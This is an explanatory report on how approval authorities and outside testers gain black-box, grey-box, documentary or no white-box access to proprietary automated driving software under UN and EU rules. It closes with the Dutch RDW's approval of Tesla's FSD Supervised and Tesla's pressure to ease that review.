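# What regulators and outside testers can see and test in proprietary automated driving systems

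## What is a driving stack, and what does access to one mean?

Automated driving is the use of software to steer, accelerate and brake a road vehicle, with a human driver supervising in some cars and nobody supervising in others. Engineers call the software that turns sensor data into these actions the driving stack. Carmakers write their own or buy one from a supplier, and they generally keep it secret from competitors and the public. Outsiders still have to judge whether the car is safe. Public authorities decide whether it may go on sale or stay on the road, consumer bodies such as Euro NCAP publish safety ratings, and university researchers look for faults. Whether tests that observe only what the car does can replace examining its software depends partly on what there is to see in it.

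### The parts of a stack

Older stacks are pipelines of separate modules, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes their usual order. Cameras, radar and laser scanners collect raw data, and a localisation layer compares the data with a map to work out where the car is. Perception detects and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning computes a path for the car, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

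Suppose a car on a motorway moves into the lane ahead of an automated car. The automated car's perception system outputs a box with the other car's position and speed, prediction outputs its likely path across the lane line, and planning outputs a lower speed for the automated car. If the automated car brakes too late, an engineer with the recordings can check each of these outputs. The box may have appeared late, or it may have appeared in time but the predicted path kept the other car in its original lane. These faults need different repairs, but an observer at the roadside would see only late braking in either case.

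An end-to-end system is a neural network that engineers train as a whole, on driving data, to turn sensor data into driving commands or a path. Tesla switched to this design in 2024, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. One reason for developers to switch is that errors in a modular stack pass from one module to the next, as *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) notes. Another is that a perception module can score well on detection measures that have little to do with planning. But inspectors lose readable signals, because the network computes many numbers between camera and brake and nobody has specified that one of them should mean "car ahead, 20 metres, 70 km/h".

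How much an inspector loses depends on the design. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded, since most such systems still have a learned internal structure. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), from a group that includes the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a range, from methods that map an image and a simple route command straight to an action to methods that also train the network to report detected objects, depth or the space that traffic will soon occupy. These extra outputs help, but the car's actions need not depend on them, so a correct box around a detected object does not prove that the car braked because of that detection.

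### Who is driving

A driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises and stays responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task without human supervision, within stated road, speed and weather conditions called its operational design domain. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers inside a mapped service area, use an ADS.

The boundary depends more on who is responsible for the driving than on what the system can do. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive an entire trip while the driver watches, and Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin used the same architecture. But the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, which approved the supervised product for Dutch roads, says that a car with it is not self-driving and that the driver must always remain in control. According to the road safety group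 ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), Tesla now calls the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, and EU member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to allow it across the EU.

If an assistance system misses a car cutting in, the driver may still brake, so a tester must also examine how well the system keeps the driver attentive. An ADS cannot rely on a driver to brake when it misses the car.

### Four kinds of access

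*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies the software-testing terms black-box, grey-box and white-box to AI systems in general. The terms also apply to cars, with small changes. A hypothetical tester has one car, a closed track, a remote-controlled dummy vehicle and one afternoon.

With black-box access, the tester controls the situation the car meets and observes only what the car does. The tester can send the dummy across the lane line at a chosen speed and distance, then measure when the car brakes, how hard, and how close it comes. At ten minutes a run, the tester can complete 24 runs in four hours. The results reliably show how this car behaved with this version of the software, but they don't show the cause of any late reaction.

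Grey-box access adds some internal signals or controls, such as logs, lists of detected objects or the ability to inject faults. The tester runs the same tests but can now compare the log with the track measurements and find, say, that the stack detected the dummy nearly a second late and then braked promptly. The tester could also blank out a camera and repeat the run. How much this adds depends on which signals the maker shares, and Casper and colleagues stress that grey-box access comes in many degrees.

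White-box access means that the tester can inspect and run the code and the trained network, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and its gradients. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, so the tester can use it to look for the small changes to a scene that would delay braking most. The tester could also replay one recorded cut-in on a computer with thousands of variations, without driving the car. This requires a working installation and the maker's tools, and someone new to a production stack could easily spend hours finding the right files.

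Documentary access lets the tester read design documents, test records and safety arguments, and question staff, without necessarily running anything. For example, the tester could read the maker's cut-in tests, notice that none used a gap below 15 metres, and ask an engineer why. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access and include source code in it. For a car, it makes more sense to group the code with the network, because together they control how it drives.

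Authorities combine these kinds of access because none can replace the others. Testers need the car to check the claims in the documents, but they cannot explain the car's behaviour without those documents. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, for example, describes both RDW's own test runs and its check of how Tesla had collected its data.

Researchers on AI auditing disagree about how much an auditor can learn from black-box access alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that such access is the minimum an auditor needs, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, and that it suits AI well because an auditor can query a system repeatedly. Casper and colleagues argue that it is not enough, because there are too many possible inputs to cover, testers fall back on rules of thumb to choose among them, and nobody can examine the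 components separately. Both positions can be right, since the minimum may still be too little. Repeated querying is much harder with cars, however. An auditor can put thousands of prompts to a chatbot in the time a track team needs for 24 runs, and the light, wind and tyres differ from run to run. A simulator would remove these limits, but the tester would need a copy of the real stack or a connection to it, which usually requires the maker's cooperation.

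### Permission before sale, or checks afterwards

Type approval is the permission a manufacturer needs from a public authority before sale, and one approval covers every vehicle of a given type. The EU's framework law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), assigns the decision to national approval authorities, such as RDW or the German KBA. RDW issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and their components. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) explains that the authorities designate technical services to test and inspect on their behalf, either at the services' own sites or on the carmaker's premises. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Type Approval for Automotive Systems and Components* describes the agency as both an approval authority and a technical service.

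Under self-certification, the American system, the maker declares that its vehicle meets the rules and the regulator checks afterwards. A maker that needs a certificate has a strong reason to give the authority access to information before the first sale, whereas a regulator that checks afterwards must first find grounds for asking, though by then it has crashes and complaints to draw on. European stakeholders in an older EU review by the consultancy CSES did not want the American model. They expected more uncertainty, many more checks after sale and a higher risk of lawsuits. Their preference is weak evidence of which system catches more faults.

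EU countries also check vehicles after type approval. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, with a minimum of five a year. A country that registers 400,000 vehicles a year must therefore run at least ten tests, which cover everything from exhaust gas to brakes.

The carmaker pays for most of the testing and approval work before sale. Under RDW's *General conditions testing and approval* (2025), the applicant pays set rates, and a certificate becomes valid only when RDW has received the full amount. Besides testing, the German technical service GTÜ offers manufacturers advice on interpreting the rules and handles communication with the KBA, according to its *Technical Service* page. After Volkswagen admitted fitting software that recognised the laboratory emissions test, the campaign group Transport & Environment (2016) objected that carmakers could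 pick any of 28 national authorities for emissions approval, and that the tests often took place in the makers' own laboratories, with paid technical services as witnesses. The European Commission then proposed that manufacturers should stop paying technical services directly, but the final deal left this out, according to EUbusiness' *Dieselgate* (2017). The law did include regular audits of the technical services.

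For learned driving software, a lack of competence among testers may be a larger problem than payment. A right to inspect a network is of little use to an organisation with no staff able to do it. In the recitals to the 2018 law, the European Parliament and Council warn that technical progress has raised the risk that technical services lack the competence to test new technologies.

### From a sentence to one exact case

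Whatever their access, testers need a way to write down the situations they use. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of description that the field has widely adopted. A functional scenario is in words: on a straight motorway, a slower car from the next lane cuts in ahead of the tested car. A logical scenario replaces the words with quantities and gives each a range, optionally with probabilities or conditions, here that the other car must be the slower one. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every quantity. With illustrative numbers, the cut-in looks like this:

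| Quantity | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car | 60 to 130 km/h | 110 km/h |
| Speed of the car cutting in | 40 to 120 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Gap as it crosses the lane line | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Its sideways speed | 0.5 to 2 m/s | 1 m/s |

Only a concrete scenario can run on a track or in a simulator. To make it a test case, the tester must add the expected behaviour, for example that the cars do not touch.

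Taking ten values from the range of each of the four quantities gives 10,000 combinations. Thousands remain after removing those in which the other car is faster, and varying the rain, the bend or the colour of the other car would add more. Menzel and colleagues mention established ways of picking representative values, but concede that these lack a method for determining what coverage would be meaningful.

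### Working through a list, or hunting for failures

Compliance testing runs a known list of test cases and records a pass or a fail for each. Every maker faces the same list, so the results are comparable and an authority can defend a refusal. Makers can also prepare for the tests, which is sensible engineering but means that little in the test is likely to surprise them. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that derived logical scenarios for an automated lane keeping system from a UN regulation.

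Adversarial testing is a search for situations in which the system fails, and the tester uses each result to choose the next run. In the case above, the tested car closes on the other at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. If it starts to brake after half a second, 14.4 metres of the 20-metre gap remain, and it must slow by about 4.3 metres per second every second to avoid contact, which is firm but ordinary braking. The tester therefore shortens the gap. At 12 metres, the same delay leaves 6.4 metres, and the car must slow by about 9.6 metres per second every second, close to the limit of tyres on dry asphalt. The car will probably begin to fail at some gap between 12 and 20 metres.

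A crash at 12 metres may not be evidence of a fault in the software, since few human drivers would have avoided it either. An adversarial tester therefore has to show that a failure was avoidable and could plausibly happen on a real road. A single failure that meets both conditions proves that the weakness exists, but not how often drivers will encounter it. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the system may be sound or the search may have been poor. Black-box access is enough to run such a search, but at 24 runs an afternoon, the result depends heavily on how well the tester chooses the next case.

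## What do UN and EU rules let an approval authority see and test?

An approval authority can ask for much more than a test car and a short track test, because a manufacturer that refuses gets no certificate. Its powers come from UN and EU rules. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which meets under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes the UN regulations. Countries that apply one of these regulations recognise each other's approvals under it. The European Commission adds rules for the EU that borrow heavily from the UN texts.

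### Regulation 157: automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car along motorway-like roads without supervision until they ask the driver to take over. It entered into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

The maker must give the authority a documentation package that explains what the system does, how its parts connect, what its limits are and how it stays safe when a part fails. The maker may keep the confidential analyses behind this explanation, such as its study of possible hazards, but must let inspectors examine them, for example at its engineering offices.

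The regulation lists a minimum set of track tests: holding the lane, stopping for an obstacle, following another vehicle, reacting to a cut-in, avoiding an obstacle that appears when the car ahead swerves away, and showing the sensors' range. The technical service chooses the speeds and distances and may add tests within the system's declared limits. It also checks how the system reacts to simulated faults in individual units. The maker therefore knows the kinds of situation in advance but does not necessarily know the exact scenarios, although it can use a formula for cut-ins to work out which collisions the system must avoid.

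### Regulation 171: driver assistance

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to driver assistance systems. RDW relied on it for Tesla's system, together with an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's framework law. The maker submits a representative car, documentation of the system's basic design and its links to other vehicle systems, and an outline to help the authority choose its checks. The authority then audits the documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The maker monitors the system in use. As under Regulation 157, the maker retains its confidential analyses but makes them available for inspection, and the testers simulate faults.

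An earlier regulation on steering set specific requirements for each use. Regulation 171's requirements are more general. UNECE argues that audit, tests and monitoring together make up for the situations that nobody assesses directly, but this argument depends on how good the audit is.

The wording of each requirement reflects how far UNECE thinks a test can verify it. If the system "shall" do something, it must do so in every relevant test. If it "shall aim to" do something, the circumstances may excuse a failure. If it "shall be designed to" do something, such as follow national traffic rules in manoeuvres it starts, UNECE considers performance hard to verify directly. The authority therefore supplements the tests by assessing the design, including the control strategies, but this does not give it a right to see the code.

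Driver attention is also hard to test. The system must monitor the driver for physical signs that they have stopped supervising, and a tester can check that it issues warnings. But UNECE concedes that this monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver who is looking at the road is also thinking about it.

### Driverless vehicles in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to vehicles that need no driver at all. It covers transport of passengers or goods within a predefined area, trips between fixed hubs, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The maker's documentation has three parts:

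| Part | Main contents | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Information document | Short description of the system, its operational design domain, its sensors and the maker's own validation | The authority, as part of the approval |
| Formal documentation package | Every input and output variable, the effect of each input on behaviour, components and connections, control strategies, safety measures | The authority, for at least 10 years after production ends |
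| Confidential material | Hazard and failure analyses, validation plans and results | The maker, for 10 years after production ends, open for inspection |

An inspector may have to read the most revealing documents at the maker's offices and leave them there. The maker must also keep its analyses open to inspection after approval, so the inspector can return with new questions. The authority makes spot checks to see whether the safety argument is logical and whether the maker has built what the documents describe, but it is not expected to check every function.

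The authority must also run or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they fit the operational design domain. They range from lane changes and roundabouts to a test that the vehicle does not brake hard for a manhole lid. The rules fix some of the numbers. A dummy pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h, a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h, and the lane-keeping test lasts at least five minutes. The authority chooses other details, such as the vehicle's speed, the type and position of the target and the curve of the lane. It can also add any scenario within the operational design domain. Simulation can supplement but not replace these tests.

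The rules also fix part of the pass mark. In the cut-in where the tested car closes on the other at 40 km/h, a car with belted passengers must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above 1.18 seconds when the other car enters its lane, a gap of about 13 metres, and the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A crash after a closer cut-in would not be a failure. A maker may depart from the listed parameters if it documents its own measures and assumptions and shows that they leave no unreasonable risk.

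The maker also sets the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is permitted to drive itself, and the authority drops any listed test that falls outside it. This is sensible, since a shuttle that runs only on dry days need not prove that it can handle snow. But it also lets the maker limit what the authority can test. Beyond the permitted conditions, the authority can test only whether the vehicle recognises that it is leaving them and stops safely.

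Testers check how the system responds to faults by applying false signals to electrical units or mechanical elements. This is a coarse form of grey-box access. The regulation defines a "unit" as the smallest component that the maker treats as a single item for analysis or replacement. If perception and planning run in separate units, a tester can presumably falsify what one sends to the other. If a single network on one computer does both jobs, the tester can disturb its inputs or outputs, but the regulation provides no way to create a fault inside the network.

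The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March, mainly for valet parking. Registrations of driverless vehicles had been limited to 1,500 per type per year, and the Commission wanted to lift that limit for valet parking first. The new annex describes the tester's powers more specifically. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can require the maker to run additional scenarios. Testers cover a sensor, cut a sensor's data connection, interrupt the wireless signal and disable a vehicle system. They also place objects at random in the car's path, using ones that are difficult for the sensors, such as those with little contrast to the background.

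One weakness is that the maker has a say in how hard the test is. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" around the car and in its path. The annex defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the maker specifies it. The authority can, however, require further tests.

With this much discretion, authorities could easily apply the same rules differently. The Commission has published guidance since 2024 to make their practice more uniform. An addendum by its Joint Research Centre, JRC (2025), covers the authority's own tests and the operational design domain.

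### Regulation 185 and its global counterpart

In June 2026 the World Forum adopted two texts for automated driving systems in general. UN Regulation 185 is for countries with type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 has similar content but also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that, as a result, an approval authority reviews the maker's safety case under the UN regulation, while a designated assessor may do so under the global one.

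No authority can grant an approval under Regulation 185 before the end of January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the rules' entry into force roughly a month away, which was too early for Regulation 185. A guidance document on both texts is also not final, and the working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, plans to vote on it in March 2027, according to *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN vehicle documents.

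The new texts have fewer fixed tests than the older ones. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the new texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria. The overall standard is that the system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

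### An approval under Regulation 185, step by step

Suppose a carmaker applies for approval of a system that drives on motorways without supervision. The EU's 2022 regulation sets out steps similar to those in Regulation 185, often in more detail, and helps show what the authority would do.

The authority audits the maker's safety management system, meaning the processes, staff and responsibilities by which the company keeps its vehicles safe from design to scrapping. An auditor might ask what happens when a test driver reports that the system reacted late to another vehicle cutting in, who decides whether it is serious, and who can stop a software release. The audit gives the authority access to documents, which are more about the company than the car. Under the European Commission's rules, the resulting certificate lasts up to three years. The authority can check at any time that the maker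 still meets the conditions, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the maker does not address immediately.

The authority then reviews the safety case, which is the maker's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. In this example, the maker might claim that the car avoids every cut-in collision that a careful driver would avoid. It would divide the claim by speed, gap and weather, and support each part with simulations, track tests and road data. This is also documentary access, so the reviewer can notice that the evidence doesn't cover motorcycles or wet roads, but has to trust the recorded results unless the authority checks some of them.

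How the reviewer should respond to such a gap was still under discussion in April 2026. SAE, the engineering standards body, proposed guidance under which the authority or its technical service would tell the maker which situations were missing and request further evidence "under agreed upon protocols", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The maker would usually run any further tests itself.

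Much of the maker's evidence will come from simulation, so the authority also has to judge whether the simulator is credible. The European Commission's rules give the fullest account of how to do this. Under them, the maker documents its tool versions, the team's skills, the source of the data and the assumptions in each model. It compares simulated and real runs on measures such as the car's position, the time to collision and the moment of braking, and must justify the difference it tolerates. It also varies the inputs to find which matter most, estimates the uncertainty of the results and adds a safety margin where necessary.

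Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the simulator predicts the car will stay 3 metres behind a vehicle that cuts in, but on the track it comes within 2 metres. Because the simulator was off by a metre, passing a test in it by half a metre would be weak evidence. The authority assesses the maker's comparison of simulator and track results and may carry out its own physical tests. It mostly sees documents, but has black-box access when it repeats a run on the track. The rules also mention code verification, but this applies to the simulator, and the maker carries it out and documents it.

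The authority then runs or witnesses confirmatory tests to check the maker's claims. The European Commission proposed guidance under which the assessor could use the system description, the safety concept and the safety case's claims to choose scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The tests could also be virtual, within the simulator's proven scope. A track test gives the authority black-box access, or grey-box access if the authority also reads logs or causes faults.

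GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that SAE wanted the guidance to say that confirmatory tests verify the accuracy of the maker's own testing, and to replace "trustworthy" with "accurate". This matters because an authority that only repeats the maker's runs will mainly catch wrong or invented results, while one that looks for new failures may find situations the maker never considered. SAE's proposal does let assessors ask for additional scenarios during the review, but it would leave the maker in charge of most of the search for new failures.

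After sale, the maker monitors its vehicles and reports to the authorities. Under the European Commission's rules, it must report without delay any collision that causes injury or serious damage. It has one month to report certain other problems that it needs to fix, such as driving outside the operational design domain. Once a year it submits totals per hour or per kilometre, and the authorities can ask for the data behind them. The authorities have documentary access when they read these reports and grey-box access when they obtain logs.

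The car must log when emergency braking begins, when it detects a collision and when a component fails, along with its position and software version. But the time stamps only have to be accurate to within one second. If the driving system detected a cutting-in car half a second late, this log could not show the delay, although the maker's own logs might.

Near misses could give earlier warnings. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Commission wants to extend the analysis to other datasets, so reporting rules based on such measures probably won't come soon.

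Software updates complicate approval further, because an approved car may soon run different software. Regulation 156 requires the maker to have a certified process for updates and to check whether each one affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the maker must go back to the authority. The authority can use an identification number to see which version of the relevant software a car has. All of this access is through documents, and it depends on the maker's judgement of what a change affects. That is harder to judge for a learned network, because retraining it to fix one situation can alter its behaviour in others.

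In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed adding an audited management system for AI that would cover data, model development, testing and changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need to approve model updates again (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Learned systems would be easier to maintain, but authorities would have fewer occasions to examine the model in use on the road.

### Source code, network weights and training data

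None of the steps above gives the authority white-box access, and the technical rules do not provide for it elsewhere. Regulations 157 and 171 let the authority see the basic design. The European Commission's 2022 regulation also requires the maker to explain the software architecture in outline, identify its design methods and tools, and show how it arrived at the system's logic. If the system keeps learning in use, the maker must also document how it processes the data. That regulation does not require the maker to hand over or open its source code, network weights or training data. The published summaries and negotiating papers for Regulation 185 mention no such requirement either.

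The EU's 2018 framework law, written after the diesel emissions scandal, grants the broadest power. It entitles approval authorities and technical services to access the software and algorithms they consider necessary for their work, which gives an EU authority a legal argument for inspecting the code. But the law does not mention network weights or training data, and it does not specify whether the authority may run the software on its own computers. The technical rules also do not describe a test that would use such access, so an authority would have to design one.

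It would also need people who could carry it out. The European Commission's rules require assessors to know the industry standards for functional safety (what happens when parts fail) and for safety of the intended function (what happens when everything works but the system misjudges the situation). Assessors must also understand how these relate to cybersecurity, but the list of required knowledge does not include machine learning.

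These gaps matter most for end-to-end systems. A maker with a modular stack can describe how a detected car's speed affects braking, but for an end-to-end network, a list of input variables and their effects could be formally complete and still be of little use to the reader. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan raised the problem with the UN drafting group in October 2026, citing limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. Japan's plan is to identify the issues, discuss possible requirements for end-to-end systems and only then amend the rules. This process is therefore unlikely to create a right to look inside a network any time soon.

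Sometimes the carmaker does not have the code either, because it buys the driving system from a supplier. The British government and its Vehicle Certification Agency have considered whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, which would allow one independent audit to cover several car models. GlobalAutoRegs also lists their doubts, including that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility would be unclear.

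### Why rely on a safety case?

The main argument for safety cases is that no fixed list of tests fits every system. A valet parking system and a motorway lorry face different dangers, and a list that covered both would be long and soon out of date. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the safety case with a single performance threshold that every vehicle must meet. With a safety case, the maker must explain why its evidence is sufficient for its system, and it usually knows better than anyone which situations are difficult.

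A fixed test programme also cannot show whether a vehicle is as safe as regulators want. The European Commission suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, but track tests last only hours or days. Any argument that a vehicle meets that limit therefore has to combine track tests with simulation, road data and analysis of the design. For the same reason, the EU rules require the maker to show that the vehicle is also safe in untested conditions.

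But the company seeking approval writes the safety case. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, selects many of the scenarios and chooses the tools, subject to the authority's assessment. The assessor has to find what is missing from a long, well-organised argument, which is harder than checking a result against a limit. Without a fixed list of tests, regulators also find it harder to compare systems and have less firm grounds for refusing approval.

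In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision on how to assess them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK asked whether to keep, align, simplify or remove the assessment section. Until that is settled, an authority could have to enforce a requirement without knowing what evidence is enough.

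Stefano Ammirati, advocacy director of the motoring federation FIA, welcomed the UN rules but called them a beginning and not the definitive validation of the technology. In his view, the true test will be experience on the road (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

On balance, the argument for safety cases is convincing as long as the authority also runs tests that the maker did not choose. The EU rules of 2022 ensure this by requiring a minimum set of physical tests and letting the authority add scenarios. Under Regulation 185, more will depend on how the final guidance describes confirmatory tests and how much effort each authority puts into them.

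### What authorities in other countries see

Under the UN system, one authority grants an approval, and authorities in other countries that apply the regulation must normally accept it even though they have not audited the manufacturer or tested the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether Regulation 185's provisions on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that accept an approval, and the United Kingdom answered that they would apply only to those that grant one.

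GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal that would give authorities in other countries a formal chance to comment before an automated lane keeping system is approved. Before applying, the maker would tell the authorities which of them it expects to grant the approval, and briefly describe the system and its operational design domain. The granting authority would send specified information to the countries where the system could be active, at least 30 days before its decision. Their authorities could comment within 30 days, which is long enough to notice that a system cannot read a country's road signs but hardly long enough to examine a safety case. The 1958 agreement behind the UN regulations would govern any dispute. GRVA adopted amendments in September on systems that can be active in several territories.

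In the EU, the approval certificate for a driverless vehicle comes with an information document, the assessment results and the certificate for the safety management system. The approval certificate also names the countries and areas for which the maker has declared that its system complies with local traffic rules. The European Commission's template for the assessment results includes the chosen test scenarios and the reasons for choosing them. The technical service's report is more detailed and gives the conditions, measurements and outcome of each test. Another authority can request documents listed in the approval file, but the maker keeps its confidential analyses and lets the authority handling the approval inspect them.

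Even where the approval is recognized, the vehicle may still not be allowed to carry passengers in a particular city, because EU countries keep the right to regulate traffic and local transport services. Other countries' authorities receive more information after sale than before it. The maker must notify them of serious collisions, and the granting authority must share the yearly reports with them. They can also ask the maker directly for the supporting data.

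## What did the Dutch authority get when it approved Tesla's system?

On 10 April 2026, RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Dutch roads. Tesla has since renamed this driver assistance system in Europe, but most of the documents call it FSD Supervised. The case is unusually well documented because RDW has published an outline of its review, and journalists have obtained hundreds of pages of Tesla's correspondence with European regulators through public-records requests. But RDW keeps the test results secret, so outsiders can reconstruct only part of what it saw.

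### Why Tesla needed an exemption

UN Regulation 171 did not allow everything that FSD Supervised does. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, described the main differences in an account of its own assessment. The existing rules allow hands-free driving only on motorways, but Tesla's system also allows it on other roads. The system may also adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when it is unsure of the speed limit. Some requirements were written for separate systems or functions that work in parallel, and they do not fully fit an end-to-end system, which works as a single unit.

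Article 39 of the EU's framework law allows a maker to get approval for a new technology that conflicts with existing requirements if the maker shows that it is at least as safe and protects the environment at least as well. One country's authority examines the system and can grant a provisional approval valid only in that country. To extend the approval to the whole EU, the authority needs the European Commission's authorisation, on which the member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. Other member states may recognise the provisional approval before the vote.

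Ford used this route before Tesla. It has an Article 39 approval for BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on motorways, according to RDW.

Deciding on an exemption is harder for the authority than checking an ordinary requirement. The authority can check whether a car avoids a collision in a particular cut-in by comparing a measurement with a limit. But to decide whether a new system is as safe as the existing rules require, it must first choose what to measure, which cars to compare and how large a difference would matter. RDW has disclosed little about how it made these choices, although its decision is the basis for a vote by 27 countries.

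### What RDW says it did

RDW published its outline in June, after a debate in the Dutch parliament. It had assessed the system for more than 18 months. It used its own equipment to complete more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It reported more than 3,000 hours of testing.

RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD Supervised. It compared data from test vehicles that had the system with data from the most recent Tesla models without it. RDW checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

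If RDW's 3,000 hours of testing cover the 1,000 runs, the average run took three hours, so many were probably long road drives rather than short track tests. RDW has not said how many were of each kind. The 1.8 million kilometres must come largely from other driving, because at an average of 60 km/h they would take 30,000 hours, ten times as long as RDW's testing. Presumably, Tesla's test vehicles drove most of this distance and RDW checked the recordings.

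The first system approved under Regulation 157 had a narrower task than Tesla's. In December 2021, Germany's KBA approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drove without supervision on motorways at up to 60 km/h. The KBA could work from the regulation's list of track tests, and the car did not have to handle crossroads or city cyclists. RDW had to spread its runs over city streets, country roads and motorways. A thousand runs would cover only a tenth of the 10,000 combinations in the simple cut-in example, leaving none for roundabouts. However, Drive Pilot had no supervising driver to correct its mistakes.

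RDW has continued to collect data since the approval. Tesla must now report to it monthly instead of yearly, and RDW can investigate further or impose measures on the company. In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 equipped cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands (about 600 kilometres per car) without "any relevant incidents".

RDW did not define "relevant incident". Tesla had reported three collisions on smaller roads and none on highways over 23.6 million kilometres, according to Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. RDW could not immediately confirm Tesla's statement. The collisions may have been minor, or other drivers may have caused them, but without a definition the public cannot tell what RDW counted.

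### The argument over how much to test

The review looks less orderly in the correspondence between Tesla and RDW. A Reuters investigation from October, reprinted in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), found that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the examination less intensive and had some success in setting its terms and methods.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports that a Tesla employee was already pressing RDW in November 2024. The employee wrote that starting vehicle tests by the end of that month was "mission critical for ..." and that Tesla's leaders would judge RDW's goodwill by whether it met the date. Fewer than 18 months then remained before the approval, which suggests that the 18 months of assessment included some preparation.

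In April 2025, Tesla objected to a bill of €365,000 for five months of RDW's work. It called the cost extremely high and said it would withhold payment until RDW accounted for every employee's time hour by hour. It also objected to paying for five RDW employees to visit its factory near Berlin. A week after the complaint about the bill, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might "adjust or reduce the required effort".

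The €365,000 bill gives a rough idea of the size of the review. At an illustrative €200 an hour, it would pay for about 1,800 hours, or two people working full-time for five months. Money spent on travel and test facilities would reduce the hours. Tesla needed a valid certificate, so it could not have avoided paying indefinitely, but it could negotiate over each additional hour of scrutiny.

Tesla also argued that RDW should accept the company's own test reports without sending an inspector to witness the tests. RDW offered to monitor some of the tests remotely. An inspector on site can check the test setup, notice abandoned runs and ask for a repeat with a smaller gap. A remote observer may be able to do much of this with live video and data from the car, but Lambert does not say what RDW's staff could see or how many tests they watched this way.

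Another disagreement was about a meeting on over-the-air software updates, which Tesla sends to its cars through the internet. An RDW employee assured the company that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question the quality of its update process. RDW may simply have seen no need to re-examine a process that already needs a certificate under Regulation 156. However, that certificate cannot show how a particular update affects the car's driving.

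According to Schröder's *Tesla FSD in Europa* (2026), Tesla also asked for advance information about the planned tests and the names of the safety drivers, and RDW agreed. Some notice is unavoidable when a test needs a closed track, a prepared car and a qualified driver. The notice would have done little harm if it gave only the date and type of test, but it made the tests a weaker check if it included the exact speeds and distances.

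Tesla spent about $30,000 to bring RDW staff to its engineering headquarters in California, and Elon Musk met the Dutch regulators in person, according to Automotive World's summary of documents obtained by Business Insider. Such a visit can be a normal part of a review, but the records do not show whether RDW's staff read confidential analyses or watched demonstrations while there.

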